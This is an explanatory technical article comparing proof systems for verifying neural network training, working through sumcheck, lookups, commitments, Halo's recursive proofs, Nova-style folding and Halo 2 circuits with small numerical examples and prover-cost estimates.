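# Halo and other proof systems for verifying neural network training, compared on prover cost

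## What a proof of training shows and where its cost comes from

A proof of training is a cryptographic certificate that a machine-learning model resulted from a declared training procedure on particular data. The prover trains the model and produces the proof, and the verifier checks it. A typical prover is a company that says it trained a model on licensed data with a published recipe. The verifier might be a regulator or a customer who may see neither the data nor the weights, the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists ways such a company's account could be false: a fine-tuning service may skip part of a customer's data or use different settings than it promised, and a training pipeline may omit declared preprocessing or privacy steps.

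A verifier could instead rely on hardware that attests to what it ran, or on a second party that repeats the work. Attestation requires trusting the chip's vendor, and repetition requires at least one honest party among those doing the work. A cryptographic proof requires neither, and anyone can check it, but producing one takes much more computation than either alternative.

*Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* (Thaler, 2023) gives the standard textbook account of the basic terms. A proof system is sound if a false claim has only a tiny probability of passing the check. It is succinct if the proof is short and much quicker to check than the computation was to run. It is zero-knowledge if the proof reveals nothing except that the claim is true. The witness is the full set of private values that the prover must account for: weights, activations (the intermediate outputs of the model's layers),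 gradients and auxiliary values. A succinct proof is not necessarily zero-knowledge. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) notes that people in the blockchain industry often use "ZK" for proofs that are merely short, so a trainer with private data should check whether a system is zero-knowledge.

A proof is tied to one model and one dataset by commitments. A commitment is a short fingerprint that fixes data without revealing it and that the prover can later open at chosen points. The trainer publishes commitments to the dataset, the starting weights and the final weights, and the proof shows that the declared procedure produces the final weights from the dataset and starting weights. Prover overhead is the proving time divided by the time the same computation takes without a proof.

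A proof of training covers only the relation that someone specified, so it still verifies if the committed dataset contains stolen or mislabelled records. Xia and colleagues warn of a subtler gap, where a proof that a model ran correctly verifies even though the model's weights are set so that it computes no more than a far smaller model would. Such a model still has the declared design and number of weights.

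### One layer as a statement about numbers

Most of a neural network consists of layers of the form y = ReLU(Wx). The layer multiplies an input x by a table of weights W, and the function ReLU then replaces every negative result by zero. Training handles many examples at once, so x becomes a matrix X with one column per example. A very small case has two examples, (1, 3) and (4, 2):

- W has the rows (2, 1) and (1, −1).
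- X has the rows (1, 4) and (3, 2).
- The product Z = WX has the rows (5, 10) and (−2, 2).
- After ReLU, Y has the rows (5, 10) and (0, 2).

Proof systems do their arithmetic in a finite field, such as the whole numbers modulo a prime. Modulo 101, the entry −2 becomes 99. The prime has to be large enough that no true result wraps around, since 5 and 106 are the same number modulo 101. Real systems use primes that are 31 to about 256 bits long.

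Most provers represent fractions in fixed-point arithmetic, which stores a number as a scaled integer. At a scale of 2^16, for example, 0.75 becomes 49,152. Multiplying two such numbers gives a result at a scale of 2^32, so the prover has to divide and round after each product, and the proof has to cover the rounding as well.

### Sumcheck on a matrix product

The verifier could check Z = WX by redoing the multiplication, but the proof is meant to spare the verifier that work. Sumcheck, a protocol that Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan introduced around 1990, reduces a claim about a very large sum to a claim about one point. It works as follows for the small layer.

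The verifier first picks two random numbers, say r = 3 for the rows and s = 2 for the columns. These define blends. Weighting the first row by 1 − r and the second by r gives the first row when r is 0, the second when r is 1, and a mixture for any other r. With r = 3, the rows of W blend into −2 × (2, 1) + 3 × (1, −1) = (−1, −5). With s = 2, the columns of X blend into −1 × (1, 3) + 2 × (4, 2) = (7, 1). If the product is right, blending Z in both directions must give the same number as multiplying the blended row by the blended column. It does: both are −12. (The technical name for a blended table is its multilinear extension, the only polynomial that agrees with the table at the positions 0 and 1 and is linear in each variable.)

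Suppose the prover had claimed 3 instead of 2 in the bottom right corner of Z. The blend of the false table would be −6, and the prover would have to show that a sum equals −6 when it actually equals −12.

That sum has two terms, (−1) × 7 and (−5) × 1. In place of the terms the prover sends one polynomial, the product of the two blends at a general position t:

g(t) = (−1 − 4t)(7 − 6t) = 24t² − 22t − 7

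The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = −7 − 5 = −12. It then picks a random t, say 2, and computes g(2) = 45. The only remaining check is whether W at the blended position (3, 2) times X at the blended position (2, 2) equals 45. The two values are −9 and −5, so it does.

A cheating prover who needs the total −6 must send a different quadratic. Two different quadratics agree at no more than two points, so at least 99 of the 101 possible values of t reveal the cheating. Thaler's textbook proves that, in general, the chance of cheating undetected is at most the number of rounds times the degree of the polynomials, divided by the size of the field. For matrices 1,024 wide there are ten rounds of degree 2, so this bound is 20 divided by the field size, which is negligible in a 128-bit field.

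Larger matrices need more rounds because each round halves the list of terms. Georgetown University's *Lecture 5*, slides on this protocol, puts the whole exchange at 264 bytes for matrices 1,024 wide and 288 bytes for matrices 2,048 wide.

The prover's extra work comes almost entirely from the blending, which uses each of the n² entries of W and each entry of X once. The blending produces two lists of length n, and the rounds on them handle n terms, then n/2, then n/4, fewer than 2n in all. The extra work therefore grows as n². Computing the product itself by the ordinary method takes n multiplications for each of its n² entries, or n³ in total. Doubling the width therefore multiplies the work of computing the product by eight and the prover's extra work by four.

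Measurements in *Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation* (Thaler, 2013) support this. Multiplying matrices 1,024 wide took 2.17 seconds, and producing the prover's messages took another 0.03 seconds. At a width of 2,048, the times were 18.23 and 0.13 seconds, so the proof added less than one per cent to the multiplication time.

That is not the overhead of proving a neural network. The baseline was a sequential program using the schoolbook method, which is far slower than multiplication on the hardware people use to train models. The verifier held both input matrices, so the proof needed no commitments. Field arithmetic also adds time, and the same multiplication took 73.65 seconds in a 61-bit field, about four times as long as with ordinary 64-bit integers. The saving also depends on multiplying a matrix by a matrix. With a single input x, the product takes only n² operations,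 and the proof takes about as many again. A batch of b examples spreads the work of blending W over b columns.

An older check, from Freivalds in 1977, requires no extra work from the prover. The verifier multiplies both sides of Z = WX by a random vector and compares the results, but it needs all of Z to do this. With sumcheck, the verifier needs only the value of Z at one blended position, so the prover can work through a deep network without sending any of the intermediate matrices.

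X is usually the output of the previous layer, so the claim that X at (2, 2) is −5 becomes the starting point for the next sumcheck. GKR, named after Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, chains sumchecks in this way from a network's output back to its input. When two computations use the same table, they produce two claims about it at different positions. Yaluhin's *Understanding GKR* explains how the verifier merges these claims with random coefficients to keep the number of claims from doubling at every layer.

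### Lookups and commitments

ReLU is hard to express with additions and multiplications because a finite field has no order. The element 99 stands for a negative number only by convention, and no short formula of these operations separates the "negative" half of the field from the rest. Provers instead use a lookup argument, a proof that every input-output pair in the computation appears in a fixed table. For the small layer, the table could run from (−50, 0) to (50, 50), and the prover would show that it contains (5, 5), (10, 10), (−2, 0) and (2, 2).

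One common method, LogUp, turns the search into an equation between two sums. The prover first commits to a count of how often the layer uses each row of the table. The verifier then picks two random numbers, α and β, and compresses each pair (z, y) into one number, z + βy. The prover shows that the sum of 1/(α + z + βy) over all the pairs used equals the same sum over the table, with each row weighted by its count. A false pair such as (−2, 3) contributes a fraction that no row can match, except for a few choices of α and β. Both sides are long sums, so the prover can use sumcheck for them.

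The prover's work grows with the number of lookups and the size of the table. A table for 16-bit inputs has 65,536 rows, while one for 32-bit inputs would have over four billion, so provers split wide numbers into pieces and look up each piece separately. Provers also use lookups for rounding, square roots and the exponentials in a language model's attention layers.

In the example, the verifier needed the value of W at (3, 2). If the prover could choose W after seeing that question, it could supply whatever number made the equation work. To prevent this, the prover first publishes a polynomial commitment to W, which lets it later prove the value of W at any point the verifier picks. In some schemes, the prover encodes the data with an error-correcting code and hashes the result into a tree, whose root is the commitment. Other schemes use elliptic curves, and the commitment is a weighted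 sum of up to millions of curve points. Computing this sum, called multi-scalar multiplication (MSM), is the largest computation in the elliptic-curve schemes.

Two additions turn this exchange into a proof that a trainer can publish. First, the prover replaces the verifier's random choices with the output of a hash function applied to everything sent so far (the Fiat–Shamir transformation). Second, the prover hides the polynomials, because g(t) above carries information about W and X. In Yaluhin's description, the prover commits to a random polynomial, and the two parties run sumcheck on the polynomial under test plus a random multiple of this mask. In the last round, the prover opens the commitment at one point, and the verifier subtracts the mask's contribution.

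### Why proving is slower than computing

In practice, proving a whole network's computation takes orders of magnitude longer than performing it, even though proving a single matrix product takes little work beyond computing the product. Xia and colleagues attribute this gap to four causes.

The first source of cost is arithmetic. AI chips are fast because they have tensor cores, circuits that multiply whole blocks of 8-bit or 16-bit numbers at once. A 256-bit field element fills four 64-bit machine words, and multiplying two of them takes about 36 ordinary multiplications, counting the reduction modulo the prime. *Speeding Up Sum-Check Proving (Extended Version)* (Dao, DeStefano et al., 2026) gives a figure of 40 to 100 processor cycles. Provers on graphics processors (GPUs) do this work almost entirely on the ordinary integer units, and until very recently they left the tensor cores idle.

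Fields of 31 bits are much faster, because an element fits in one machine word, but they are too small for the random challenges. When a proof is published, a dishonest prover can retry in private until it gets a challenge that lets a false claim pass, so the challenges need at least about 128 bits. Systems with small fields draw them from an extension field whose elements each consist of, say, four small ones. One multiplication there takes about nine small multiplications, and once the first challenge has entered the blends, nearly all later values are in the larger field. But most of sumcheck's work falls in the first few rounds, when the data are still small integers, so Dao and colleagues save time by multiplying them as ordinary integers and postponing the modular reductions.

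The second cause is the size of the witness. In a layer 4,096 wide that processes 2,048 tokens (word fragments), W holds 16.8 million numbers, and X, Z and Y together hold 25.2 million. An ordinary run of the model discards Z and Y as soon as the next layer has used them. A prover must keep or recompute them, along with the rounding remainders and lookup counts. Each number also takes 32 bytes in a 256-bit field, compared with 2 bytes in a 16-bit format, so W alone grows from 34 megabytes to 537.

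The prover must also encode and hash every table it commits to, or put it through an MSM, and both take far more computation per number than the additions and multiplications of sumcheck. Xia and colleagues cite a hash-based scheme that took 463 seconds on a high-end server processor to commit to a single polynomial with 2^28 coefficients, about 1.1 gigabytes of data, and prove its value. GKR reduces this work because the prover doesn't have to commit to most intermediate layers, although the lookups make some of those commitments necessary again.

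Memory is the fourth cause, and at large sizes a lack of it can make a proof impossible. The fastest sumcheck provers hold every term of the sum in memory. A billion field elements of 32 bytes each take up 32 gigabytes, so a product of two tables that size needs 64 gigabytes, most of the memory on an 80-gigabyte GPU. Provers that hold less have to recompute more, and the older method that uses the least memory is more than ten times slower at realistic sizes. The alternative is to move data between the GPU and the host computer, and to load it again whenever the prover opens a commitment.

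The operation that takes the prover the most time depends on the proof system and the length of the input, so a chip that speeds up only one operation may do little to reduce total proving time.

### What training adds

Everything so far applies to inference, a single pass from input to output with fixed weights. A training step also runs a backward pass, which computes how each weight affected the error, and then updates the weights.

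For the small layer, suppose the error signal from the layers above is 1 for every entry of Y. ReLU passes the signal on only where Z was positive. This gives a matrix G with the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), which the proof needs a second set of lookups to confirm. The gradient for the weights is G times the transpose of X, with the rows (5, 5) and (4, 2). Another product, the transpose of W times G, carries the signal down to the layer below. So a training step has three matrix products where inference has one. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new W has the rows (1.5, 0.5) and (0.6, −1.2). The step turns whole-number weights into fractions, so even this toy case involves rounding, and the rounding error carries into every later step.

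The witness grows accordingly. In the layer with 16.8 million weights, the activations, error signals, weight gradient and new weights come to about 84 million numbers, five times the size of W, not counting the optimiser. Adam, the usual optimiser for large models, keeps two running averages for every weight and divides one by the square root of the other. The proof must cover the division and the square root, and carry both averages over to the next step.

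Training draws batches at random from the dataset, and a trainer who could choose them freely might train the model on the same preferred examples repeatedly while claiming to have drawn them at random. The proof therefore also has to show that each batch came from the committed dataset and that the order followed from a random seed the trainer could not choose to its own advantage.

Repeating the computation over many training steps adds the most to the prover's work. In inference the weights never change, so the prover commits to them once and reuses the commitment for every query. Full training changes all the weights at every step, so a proof of a run must cover each step and also show that it starts from the previous step's output. If the trainer has stored the intermediate weights, several machines can prove different steps at the same time, but the total work stays the same. Systems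 for long runs often use recursive proofs, in which each proof also shows that an earlier one was valid, so one short proof can cover the whole run.

Real training also uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after almost every operation, but the identity behind the sumcheck example holds only for exact arithmetic. Most proofs of training therefore cover a fixed-point version of the procedure.

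### Quantities that comparisons must keep apart

Published costs of proving are easy to misread, because one system's headline number often measures something different from another's.

The proving time for a run is the time per step multiplied by the number of steps, so a modest time per step can still make a full run impractical to prove. At one minute per step, a run of 100,000 steps needs 69 days of proving. Batch size also matters, because a step on 2,000 examples takes more work than a step on 16. Peak memory is a separate limit, because a prover that needs 100 gigabytes will not run on an 80-gigabyte card, even if it is fast enough.

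One-off setup consists of generating public parameters and keys and, where part of the model stays fixed, committing to that part. Xia and colleagues report it separately from proving time because a provider can spread it over many proofs, but someone who wants only one proof still has to do all of the setup. Proof size and verification time affect the verifier. Both are usually small for a single training step, but they add up if the trainer sends a separate proof for each step. For example, 100,000 proofs of one megabyte each take up 100 gigabytes.

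Prover overhead needs the most care because it is the ratio of proving time to training time, and the training time depends on the hardware. Suppose a training step takes 0.1 seconds on a GPU and 10 seconds on a CPU, and its proof takes 1,000 seconds on the same CPU. The overhead is 10,000 relative to the GPU and 100 relative to the CPU. Both figures are correct, so an overhead figure means little unless the report names the hardware used for training and for proving.

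## Halo and recursive proofs without a trusted setup

A trainer who proved a whole run in one piece would have to handle the witness for every step at once. Recursive proofs avoid this by implementing incrementally verifiable computation (IVC), which Paul Valiant proposed in 2008. IVC applies to any computation that repeats one function F from a starting state z₀, so that z₁ = F(z₀), z₂ = F(z₁) and so on.

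In training, the state would hold the weights and the optimiser's running averages. F would be one training step, with the batch as a private input. The proof for step i shows that zᵢ = F(zᵢ₋₁) and that a valid proof for step i − 1 exists. The verifier checks only the last proof, and the prover can delete the others.

The second part of the claim is hard to prove efficiently. Provers work on circuits, which are computations written as a fixed list of additions and multiplications in a finite field. Circuit size is usually measured in constraints, which are equations that each contain one multiplication. To prove that an earlier proof is valid, the prover has to write the verifier's checks as a circuit and attach it to the circuit for F. These extra constraints are the recursion overhead, and they add to the prover's work at every step.

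### Recursion before Halo

A slow verifier makes recursion impractical. If checking a proof takes more constraints than the proof covers, each proof must cover a larger circuit than the one before, and the size grows exponentially with the number of steps. The explanatory note *The Halo Effect* describes this growth for the commitment scheme that Halo uses.

According to *Fractal* (Chiesa, Ojha and Spooner, 2019), there was one efficient way around the problem at the time. The method dated from 2014 and used pairings, which are operations on elliptic-curve points that let a verifier check a multiplication between hidden numbers. Pairing-based proofs can be shorter than 200 bytes, and checking one takes only a few pairings. But the method had two drawbacks.

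A trusted setup generates a proof system's public parameters from a secret number, and anyone who keeps that number can forge proofs. *Halo*, an announcement from Electric Coin Company, the firm behind the cryptocurrency Zcash, describes such setups as hard to coordinate and says each major protocol upgrade needs a new one. The most efficient pairing-based proofs need a separate setup for each circuit, so a trainer who changed the model's design would have to repeat the setup.

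The other drawback was that recursion needs two curves that form a cycle, and the only known pairing-friendly cycles use numbers of nearly 800 bits. Such a number fills 13 machine words, compared with four for a 255-bit number, so each multiplication takes roughly ten times as much work.

Chiesa and colleagues built an alternative from hash functions that needs no trusted setup or elliptic curves. Its verifier is large when written as a circuit, taking 1.7 million constraints to check a proof for a computation of 2 million constraints. For much smaller computations, the verifier circuit is larger than the circuit for the computation itself.

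*Halo* (Bowe, Grigg and Hopwood, 2019) instead uses ordinary 255-bit curves and a commitment scheme that needs no trusted setup. The scheme's verifier is slow, but the slow part stays out of the circuit. Each step passes it on to the next, and the final verifier does it once.

### The inner product argument

Points on an elliptic curve can be added together and multiplied by whole numbers, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the number from the multiple. Halo's public parameters are a list of random points G₀, G₁, G₂ and so on. Anyone can derive these points from a hash function, so there is no secret to destroy.

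Take the polynomial p(X) = 2 + 3X + X² + 4X³. Its commitment is the single point

C = 2G₀ + 3G₁ + G₂ + 4G₃

The verifier asks for the value at X = 2, and the prover answers 44. This is the inner product of the coefficients (2, 3, 1, 4) and the powers (1, 2, 4, 8), the sum of their products entry by entry. To prove it, the two parties halve the lists of coefficients, powers and points in every round, using a random challenge ξ from the verifier. The coefficients become ξ times the first half plus the second half. The powers and the points become the first half plus ξ times the second half. (This version scales the numbers to avoid division.)

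| | Start | After ξ₁ = 3 | After ξ₂ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficients | 2, 3, 1, 4 | 7, 13 | 27 |
| Powers of 2 | 1, 2, 4, 8 | 13, 26 | 65 |
| Points | G₀, G₁, G₂, G₃ | G₀ + 3G₂, G₁ + 3G₃ | G₀ + 2G₁ + 3G₂ + 6G₃ |

Halving the lists mixes their halves, so the prover must account for the cross terms before it sees each challenge. In the first round these are r = 2 × 4 + 3 × 8 = 32 and l = 1 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 9. The verifier updates the claimed value to ξ × 44 + ξ² × r + l = 132 + 288 + 9 = 429, which equals 7 × 13 + 13 × 26. The second round turns 429 into 1,755. The prover then reveals the last coefficient, 27, and the verifier confirms that 27 × 65 = 1,755. The verifier updates the commitment in the same way, using two points the prover sends in each round, and checks that the result is 27 times the last point in the table.

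A polynomial with a million coefficients needs only 20 rounds, so the proof is short. The verifier does little work in each round. The 65 is also easy to compute, because it equals (1 + 2 × 2)(1 + 3 × 2²) = 5 × 13, with one factor per round. The last point, G₀ + 2G₁ + 3G₂ + 6G₃, takes more work. The Gs are unrelated random points, so the verifier has to go through the whole list to compute it. For a million coefficients, this is an MSM over a million points.

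### Postponing the slow check

The last point has the same form as a commitment. Call it U. It is what a prover would publish to commit to the polynomial

h(X) = 1 + 2X + 3X² + 6X³ = (1 + 2X)(1 + 3X²)

With n coefficients and k = log₂ n challenges, the polynomial is

h(X) = (1 + ξₖX)(1 + ξₖ₋₁X²)(1 + ξₖ₋₂X⁴) … (1 + ξ₁X^(n/2))

Halo weights the two halves with a challenge and its inverse, which changes h only by a constant factor. In either form, h has n coefficients but only log₂ n factors, so anyone who knows the challenges can quickly evaluate it at any point.

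The verifier can therefore take U from the prover instead of computing it, and test it at a random position. Suppose the prover sends G₀ + 2G₁ + 3G₂ + 7G₃. At X = 5, the true h equals 11 × 76 = 836, while the polynomial with the false U's coefficients equals 961. As in sumcheck, different polynomials agree at so few positions that a false U almost certainly fails the test.

To open U at that position, however, the prover needs another inner product argument, which ends in another slow check. With a single check nothing is gained. With two, the parties can merge them:

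1. An earlier proof has left the claim that U₁ commits to h₁, and a new proof adds the claim that U₂ commits to h₂.
2. A random number α combines them into the claim that U₁ + αU₂ commits to h₁ + αh₂.
3. The verifier picks a random position z and computes h₁(z) + αh₂(z) from the short products.
4. The prover opens U₁ + αU₂ at z and shows that it has this value. The opening leaves one new unchecked claim, about a point U₃.

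Bowe and colleagues call the repeated use of this trick nested amortization. Their protocol needs no separate opening for merging, because each proof already has to open several commitments. The prover adds the old U to a random combination of seven commitments and opens them together. Five such openings share the same challenges and produce only one new U. The circuit for each step performs the quick checks and passes on the new U with its 20 or so challenges. After the last step, the verifier computes one MSM to check the final U, which is almost certainly false if any earlier U was false.

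Halo's verifier has a second slow task, confirming which circuit the proof is about. The protocol adapts Sonic, an earlier proof system that encodes the circuit as a polynomial s(X, Y) with about as many terms as the circuit has parts. Fixing one variable gives a slice of this polynomial. The previous step left an unchecked commitment to the slice s(X, y_old), and the current step adds another to s(X, y_cur). The prover commits to a slice that fixes the other variable, s(x, Y), and shows that it agrees with each of these at the point they share. The prover then shows that s(x, Y) also agrees with a new slice, s(X, y_new), at a point the verifier picks at random. Only the commitment to the new slice remains unchecked, so this task doesn't grow from step to step either.

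### Why Halo needs two curves

In a curve-based commitment, the multipliers, such as the 2 in 2G₀, are integers modulo the number of points on the curve, while the points' coordinates are integers modulo a different prime. Witness values are multipliers, so a circuit proved with a given curve works in the multipliers' field. Checking the proof requires adding points, which takes arithmetic in the coordinates' field.

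A circuit can simulate arithmetic modulo another prime, but Bowe and colleagues estimate that this takes at least one constraint for every bit of the intermediate products. Multiplying two 255-bit numbers would then take several hundred constraints instead of one.

A second curve with the two primes swapped removes the problem. For example, the curve y² = x³ + 2 has 19 points when the coordinates are numbers modulo 13, and 13 points when they are numbers modulo 19 (counting the "point at infinity", which acts as zero). A proof made with the modulo-13 curve is about a circuit modulo 19, and checking it takes arithmetic modulo 13. The modulo-19 curve can prove circuits modulo 13, so the prover uses it to prove that the check was done correctly. Checking this second proof takes arithmetic modulo 19, so the prover can return to the first curve and keep alternating for as long as the computation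 lasts.

Halo's two curves, Tweedledum and Tweedledee, both have the equation y² = x³ + 5 but use different 255-bit primes. Such pairs are easy to find when neither curve has to support pairings. Some of the verifier's checks involve the scalars that multiply curve points rather than the points' coordinates. Each proof defers these checks to the next proof, which uses the other curve.

### Accumulation and folding

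The September 2019 paper gives no circuit sizes or proving times and makes no formal security claim for the recursive protocol. Its prototype came with a warning, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *halo (prototype)* (2019), that it was incomplete and full of bugs. Other researchers later supplied security proofs and a cost estimate.

*Recursive Proof Composition from Accumulation Schemes* (Bünz, Chiesa and colleagues, 2020) generalized Halo's technique by defining an accumulation scheme, which has three algorithms. The accumulation prover merges a new claim into a running accumulator, the accumulation verifier checks that the merge was correct, and the decider checks the accumulator at the end. The scheme is sound if a correct merge that produces a valid accumulator implies that the new claim and the old accumulator were both valid. Only the accumulation verifier has to run inside the circuit. For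 Halo's commitments and polynomials of degree d, it needs on the order of log d curve multiplications per claim, while checking the claim directly would need on the order of d.

Bünz and colleagues proved that any proof system with an accumulation scheme supports recursion. However, their security proof for Halo's kind of accumulation treats the hash function as an ideal random function, but a recursive prover must write a concrete hash function into the circuit. The security of the recursive system therefore rests on the heuristic assumption that the proof still holds with that function. The standard security argument for recursion also weakens with depth and is rigorous only for a constant number of levels. A training run of 100,000 steps would make a chain 100,000 levels deep. Bowe and colleagues mention the depth problem but say that no attack is known.

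Halo makes a complete succinct proof at every step and partly verifies it in the next. *Proof-Carrying Data without Succinct Arguments* (Bünz, Chiesa et al., 2021) showed that the proof for each step need not be succinct. *Nova* (Kothapalli, Setty and Tzialla, 2022) replaced the per-step proof with folding, which merges the computations themselves.

For example, under the single constraint x × x = y, one step could have x = 3 and y = 9, and another x = 2 and y = 4. Adding r times the second pair to the first gives x = 3 + 2r and y = 9 + 4r, which no longer satisfy the constraint because squaring x creates a cross term. Nova therefore uses a relaxed constraint, x × x = u × y + e, where u = 1 + r and e accounts for the cross term. In this example, e = −r. With r = 10, the folded values are x = 23, y = 49, u = 11 and e = −10, and both sides equal 529.

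The prover commits to the cross term before it learns r. If the second pair were false, say x = 2 and y = 5, the folded constraint could hold for at most two values of r. In a real circuit, x, y and e are lists with an entry for each variable or constraint, and the verifier sees only commitments to them. Updating the commitments takes two scalar multiplications, each multiplying a curve point by a field element. They make up more than half of Nova's recursion overhead, which is 20,584 constraints on one curve and 21,124 on the other.

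Kothapalli and colleagues also compare Nova's overhead with that of earlier systems. Their ratios give approximate lower bounds for pairings, Halo and the 2021 scheme:

| Approach | Main recursive work in each step's circuit | Constraints added per step |
|---|---|---|
| Pairings with a trusted setup | 3 pairings | over 200,000 |
| Fractal | hashing | 1.7 million, for a proof about 2 million |
| Halo | scalar multiplications, growing with the logarithm of the step's size | over 140,000 |
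| Bünz and colleagues (2021) | 8 scalar multiplications | over 40,000 |
| Nova | 2 scalar multiplications | about 20,000 |

The overhead has kept falling. According to its documentation, the current Nova library, *nova-snark 0.74.0*, has a recursive verifier of about 10,000 multiplication gates.

Later folding schemes reduce other parts of the prover's work. In Nova, the prover has to commit at every step to a cross term whose entries are arbitrary 255-bit numbers. Kothapalli and Setty's *NeutronNova* (2024) has the prover commit mostly to the witness itself. This suits neural networks, whose fixed-point values are mostly small, because committing to small numbers is about ten times faster than committing to arbitrary field elements. NeutronNova folds two computations with three scalar multiplications and a fixed amount of hashing. HyperNova, an earlier scheme, needs one scalar multiplication,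 but its circuit also has to verify a full sumcheck.

Researchers are also trying to replace the elliptic curves, since a large quantum computer could break them. *Accumulation Without Homomorphism* (2025) describes a scheme that uses only hash functions and error-correcting codes, but it allows a limited number of steps. *Linear-Time Accumulation Schemes* (Bünz, Chiesa and colleagues, 2025) removes that limit with WARP, whose prover takes time proportional to the size of the computation.

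Folding also requires the prover to store the full folded witness and carry it from step to step. For a step of about a million constraints, Nova's unfinished proof is roughly 65 megabytes. *Proof-Carrying Data via Holography Accumulation* (Paslis, Ràfols and Zacharakis, 2026) describes a trade-off with Halo-style accumulation, which passes on little private data but makes the prover do more work. The amount of private data matters most when several parties extend the same proof, since a single trainer can keep the data on its own machines. *Zero-Knowledge Proof-Carrying Data from Accumulation Schemes* (Zheng, Gao and Liu, 2026) reports that existing ways of hiding the data at every merge often add substantial overhead. A trainer who publishes only the last proof can avoid most of this overhead by making only that proof zero-knowledge, as Nova does.

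Bowe has returned to recursion with Ragu, a software library for Zcash. Rust Digger's *ragu* (2025) records a first placeholder release in March 2025, marked as work in progress. Lib.rs lists a package for recursive proofs from November 2025 and one for Tachyon, a planned redesign of Zcash, from February 2026. In the forum thread *Scaling Zcash*, a developer explains that Tachyon users would prove recursively that they had not already spent their coins. The developer gives no proving times, and each step of such a computation is tiny compared with a training step.

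Halo 2, a later library from the researchers who created Halo, is much more widely used than Halo. Zcash has used it for its Orchard payment pool since 2022, according to ZecHub's *Halo*, and several teams have written neural networks in it. A Halo 2 proof does not have to use recursion.

### The cost of a long run

Let P be the cost of proving one step on its own and R the cost of the recursion overhead. The work for a step does not depend on how many steps came before it, so a run of T steps costs

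T(P + R) + D

where D is the cost of finishing the proof once at the end. The size of the final proof and the time to check it depend on the size of one step but not on T.

Kothapalli and colleagues measured Nova on a cloud server with 16 cores and 64 gigabytes of memory. For a step of 2^20 constraints (about a million), P + R was about 1 microsecond per constraint, or one second per step. R accounts for about 2 per cent of the constraints. Compressing the result into a short zero-knowledge proof took about 24 microseconds per constraint, so D was about 25 seconds. At those rates, a run of 100,000 such steps would take 29 hours to prove, and the final proof would be 8 to 9 kilobytes, the same size as for a run of ten steps.

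These figures also show that recursion reduces the prover's work per step with folding, but not with Halo. A Halo prover makes a full proof for every step, and R is added to that work. Folding moves most of the work of making a proof into D. Compressing each of the 100,000 steps separately would take 29 days instead of 29 hours. This saving of about 24 times is available only once, because folding cannot postpone the commitments to new witness values that the prover must make at every step.

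For a neural network, this remaining work is very large. The layer from the previous section is 4,096 wide and processes 2,048 tokens, so each of the three matrix products in its training step contains 34 billion multiplications. With one constraint per multiplication, the step has 103 billion constraints. At Nova's measured rate, proving the step for this one layer would take almost 29 hours, plus a fiftieth of a second for recursion overhead.

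No prover could hold that many constraints in 64 gigabytes, so it would have to split the step into pieces. With pieces of a million constraints, R is repeated about 98,000 times, but adds only about 2 per cent to the work with Nova's overhead and 13 per cent with Halo's. A smaller R mainly saves memory by allowing smaller pieces. To keep the overhead to a tenth of the work, a piece needs at least 1.4 million constraints with Halo and 200,000 with Nova.

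Lowering P has a far greater effect. Sumcheck proves a matrix product without a constraint for each multiplication, so the prover commits to about 84 million numbers for the layer's training step. If each commitment took one microsecond, proving the step would take 84 seconds instead of 29 hours, before counting lookups and rounding. This speedup of more than a thousand times would come entirely from changing how the step is proved.

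Kothapalli and Setty describe the same effect in two zkVMs, virtual machines that produce a proof that a program ran correctly. The folding-based version of Nexus can prove programs of any length in limited memory, but its circuit uses 15,000 constraints for every processor cycle. Jolt, which used no folding, was more than a thousand times faster because it needs much less computation to prove each cycle, but its memory use restricted it to short programs.

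Linking the steps also takes a lot of computation in training. Nova's circuit hashes the state it receives and the state it passes on. This takes few constraints for a small program, but in training the state includes every weight in the model. Using Nova directly would mean hashing millions of weights twice per step inside the circuit, and this work also counts toward P.

Finally, the chain is sequential. The proof for step 500 takes the proof for step 499 as an input, so the prover must finish the proofs in order, even if training is already complete. More machines can share the work within a step, but they cannot start on later steps. At 84 seconds per step, 100,000 steps of the single layer would take 97 days. Merging proofs in a tree instead of a chain lets machines prove separate stretches of the run at the same time, but the total work still includes P for every step.

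## Neural networks in Halo 2 circuits and in ZKTorch

Several of the best-known general-purpose provers for neural networks use the Halo 2 library. They use its circuit format, which lays out a computation as a large table, but almost none of Halo's recursion. The size of the table largely determines what they can prove.

### A computation as a table

A Halo 2 circuit is a grid of field elements, a format that comes from an earlier proof system called Plonk. The small layer from the first section fits in four rows, one for each entry of Z = WX. The cells a₁ and a₂ hold a row of W, b₁ and b₂ hold a column of X, and y is ReLU(z):

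| a₁ | a₂ | b₁ | b₂ | z | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Three kinds of rule constrain the cells. A custom gate is a polynomial equation that must hold on each row that uses it, here a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ − z = 0. A lookup requires the pair (z, y) to appear in the fixed table for ReLU. A copy constraint forces two cells to be equal, which here ensures that the first and second rows use the same weight, 2. If a dot product is too long for one row, it continues on the next, and an extra cell carries the running total.

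The prover then turns every column into a polynomial. Modulo 101, the powers of 10 are 1, 10, 100 and 91, after which they repeat, so these four numbers can label the rows. The column z becomes the only polynomial of degree below 4 that takes the values 5, 10, −2 and 2 at those labels:

z(X) = 29 + 7X + 23X² + 47X³

Finding the coefficients takes a Fourier transform over the finite field, and for n rows the work grows as n log n. The gate holds on all four rows exactly when the polynomial a₁(X)b₁(X) + a₂(X)b₂(X) − z(X) is a multiple of X⁴ − 1. The prover divides this polynomial by X⁴ − 1 and commits to the columns and the quotient. The verifier checks at one random point that the polynomial equals the quotient times X⁴ − 1.

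Each column the prover fills in therefore needs Fourier transforms and an MSM with as many curve points as the grid has rows. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) lists four factors that increase the prover's work: more rows, more columns, higher-degree gates and more lookup tables. The number of rows must be a power of two, so a circuit that is one row too long for a grid needs one with twice as many rows. A lookup table cannot have more entries than the grid has rows, so even a tiny network needs at least 65,536 rows if it uses a table for 16-bit inputs.

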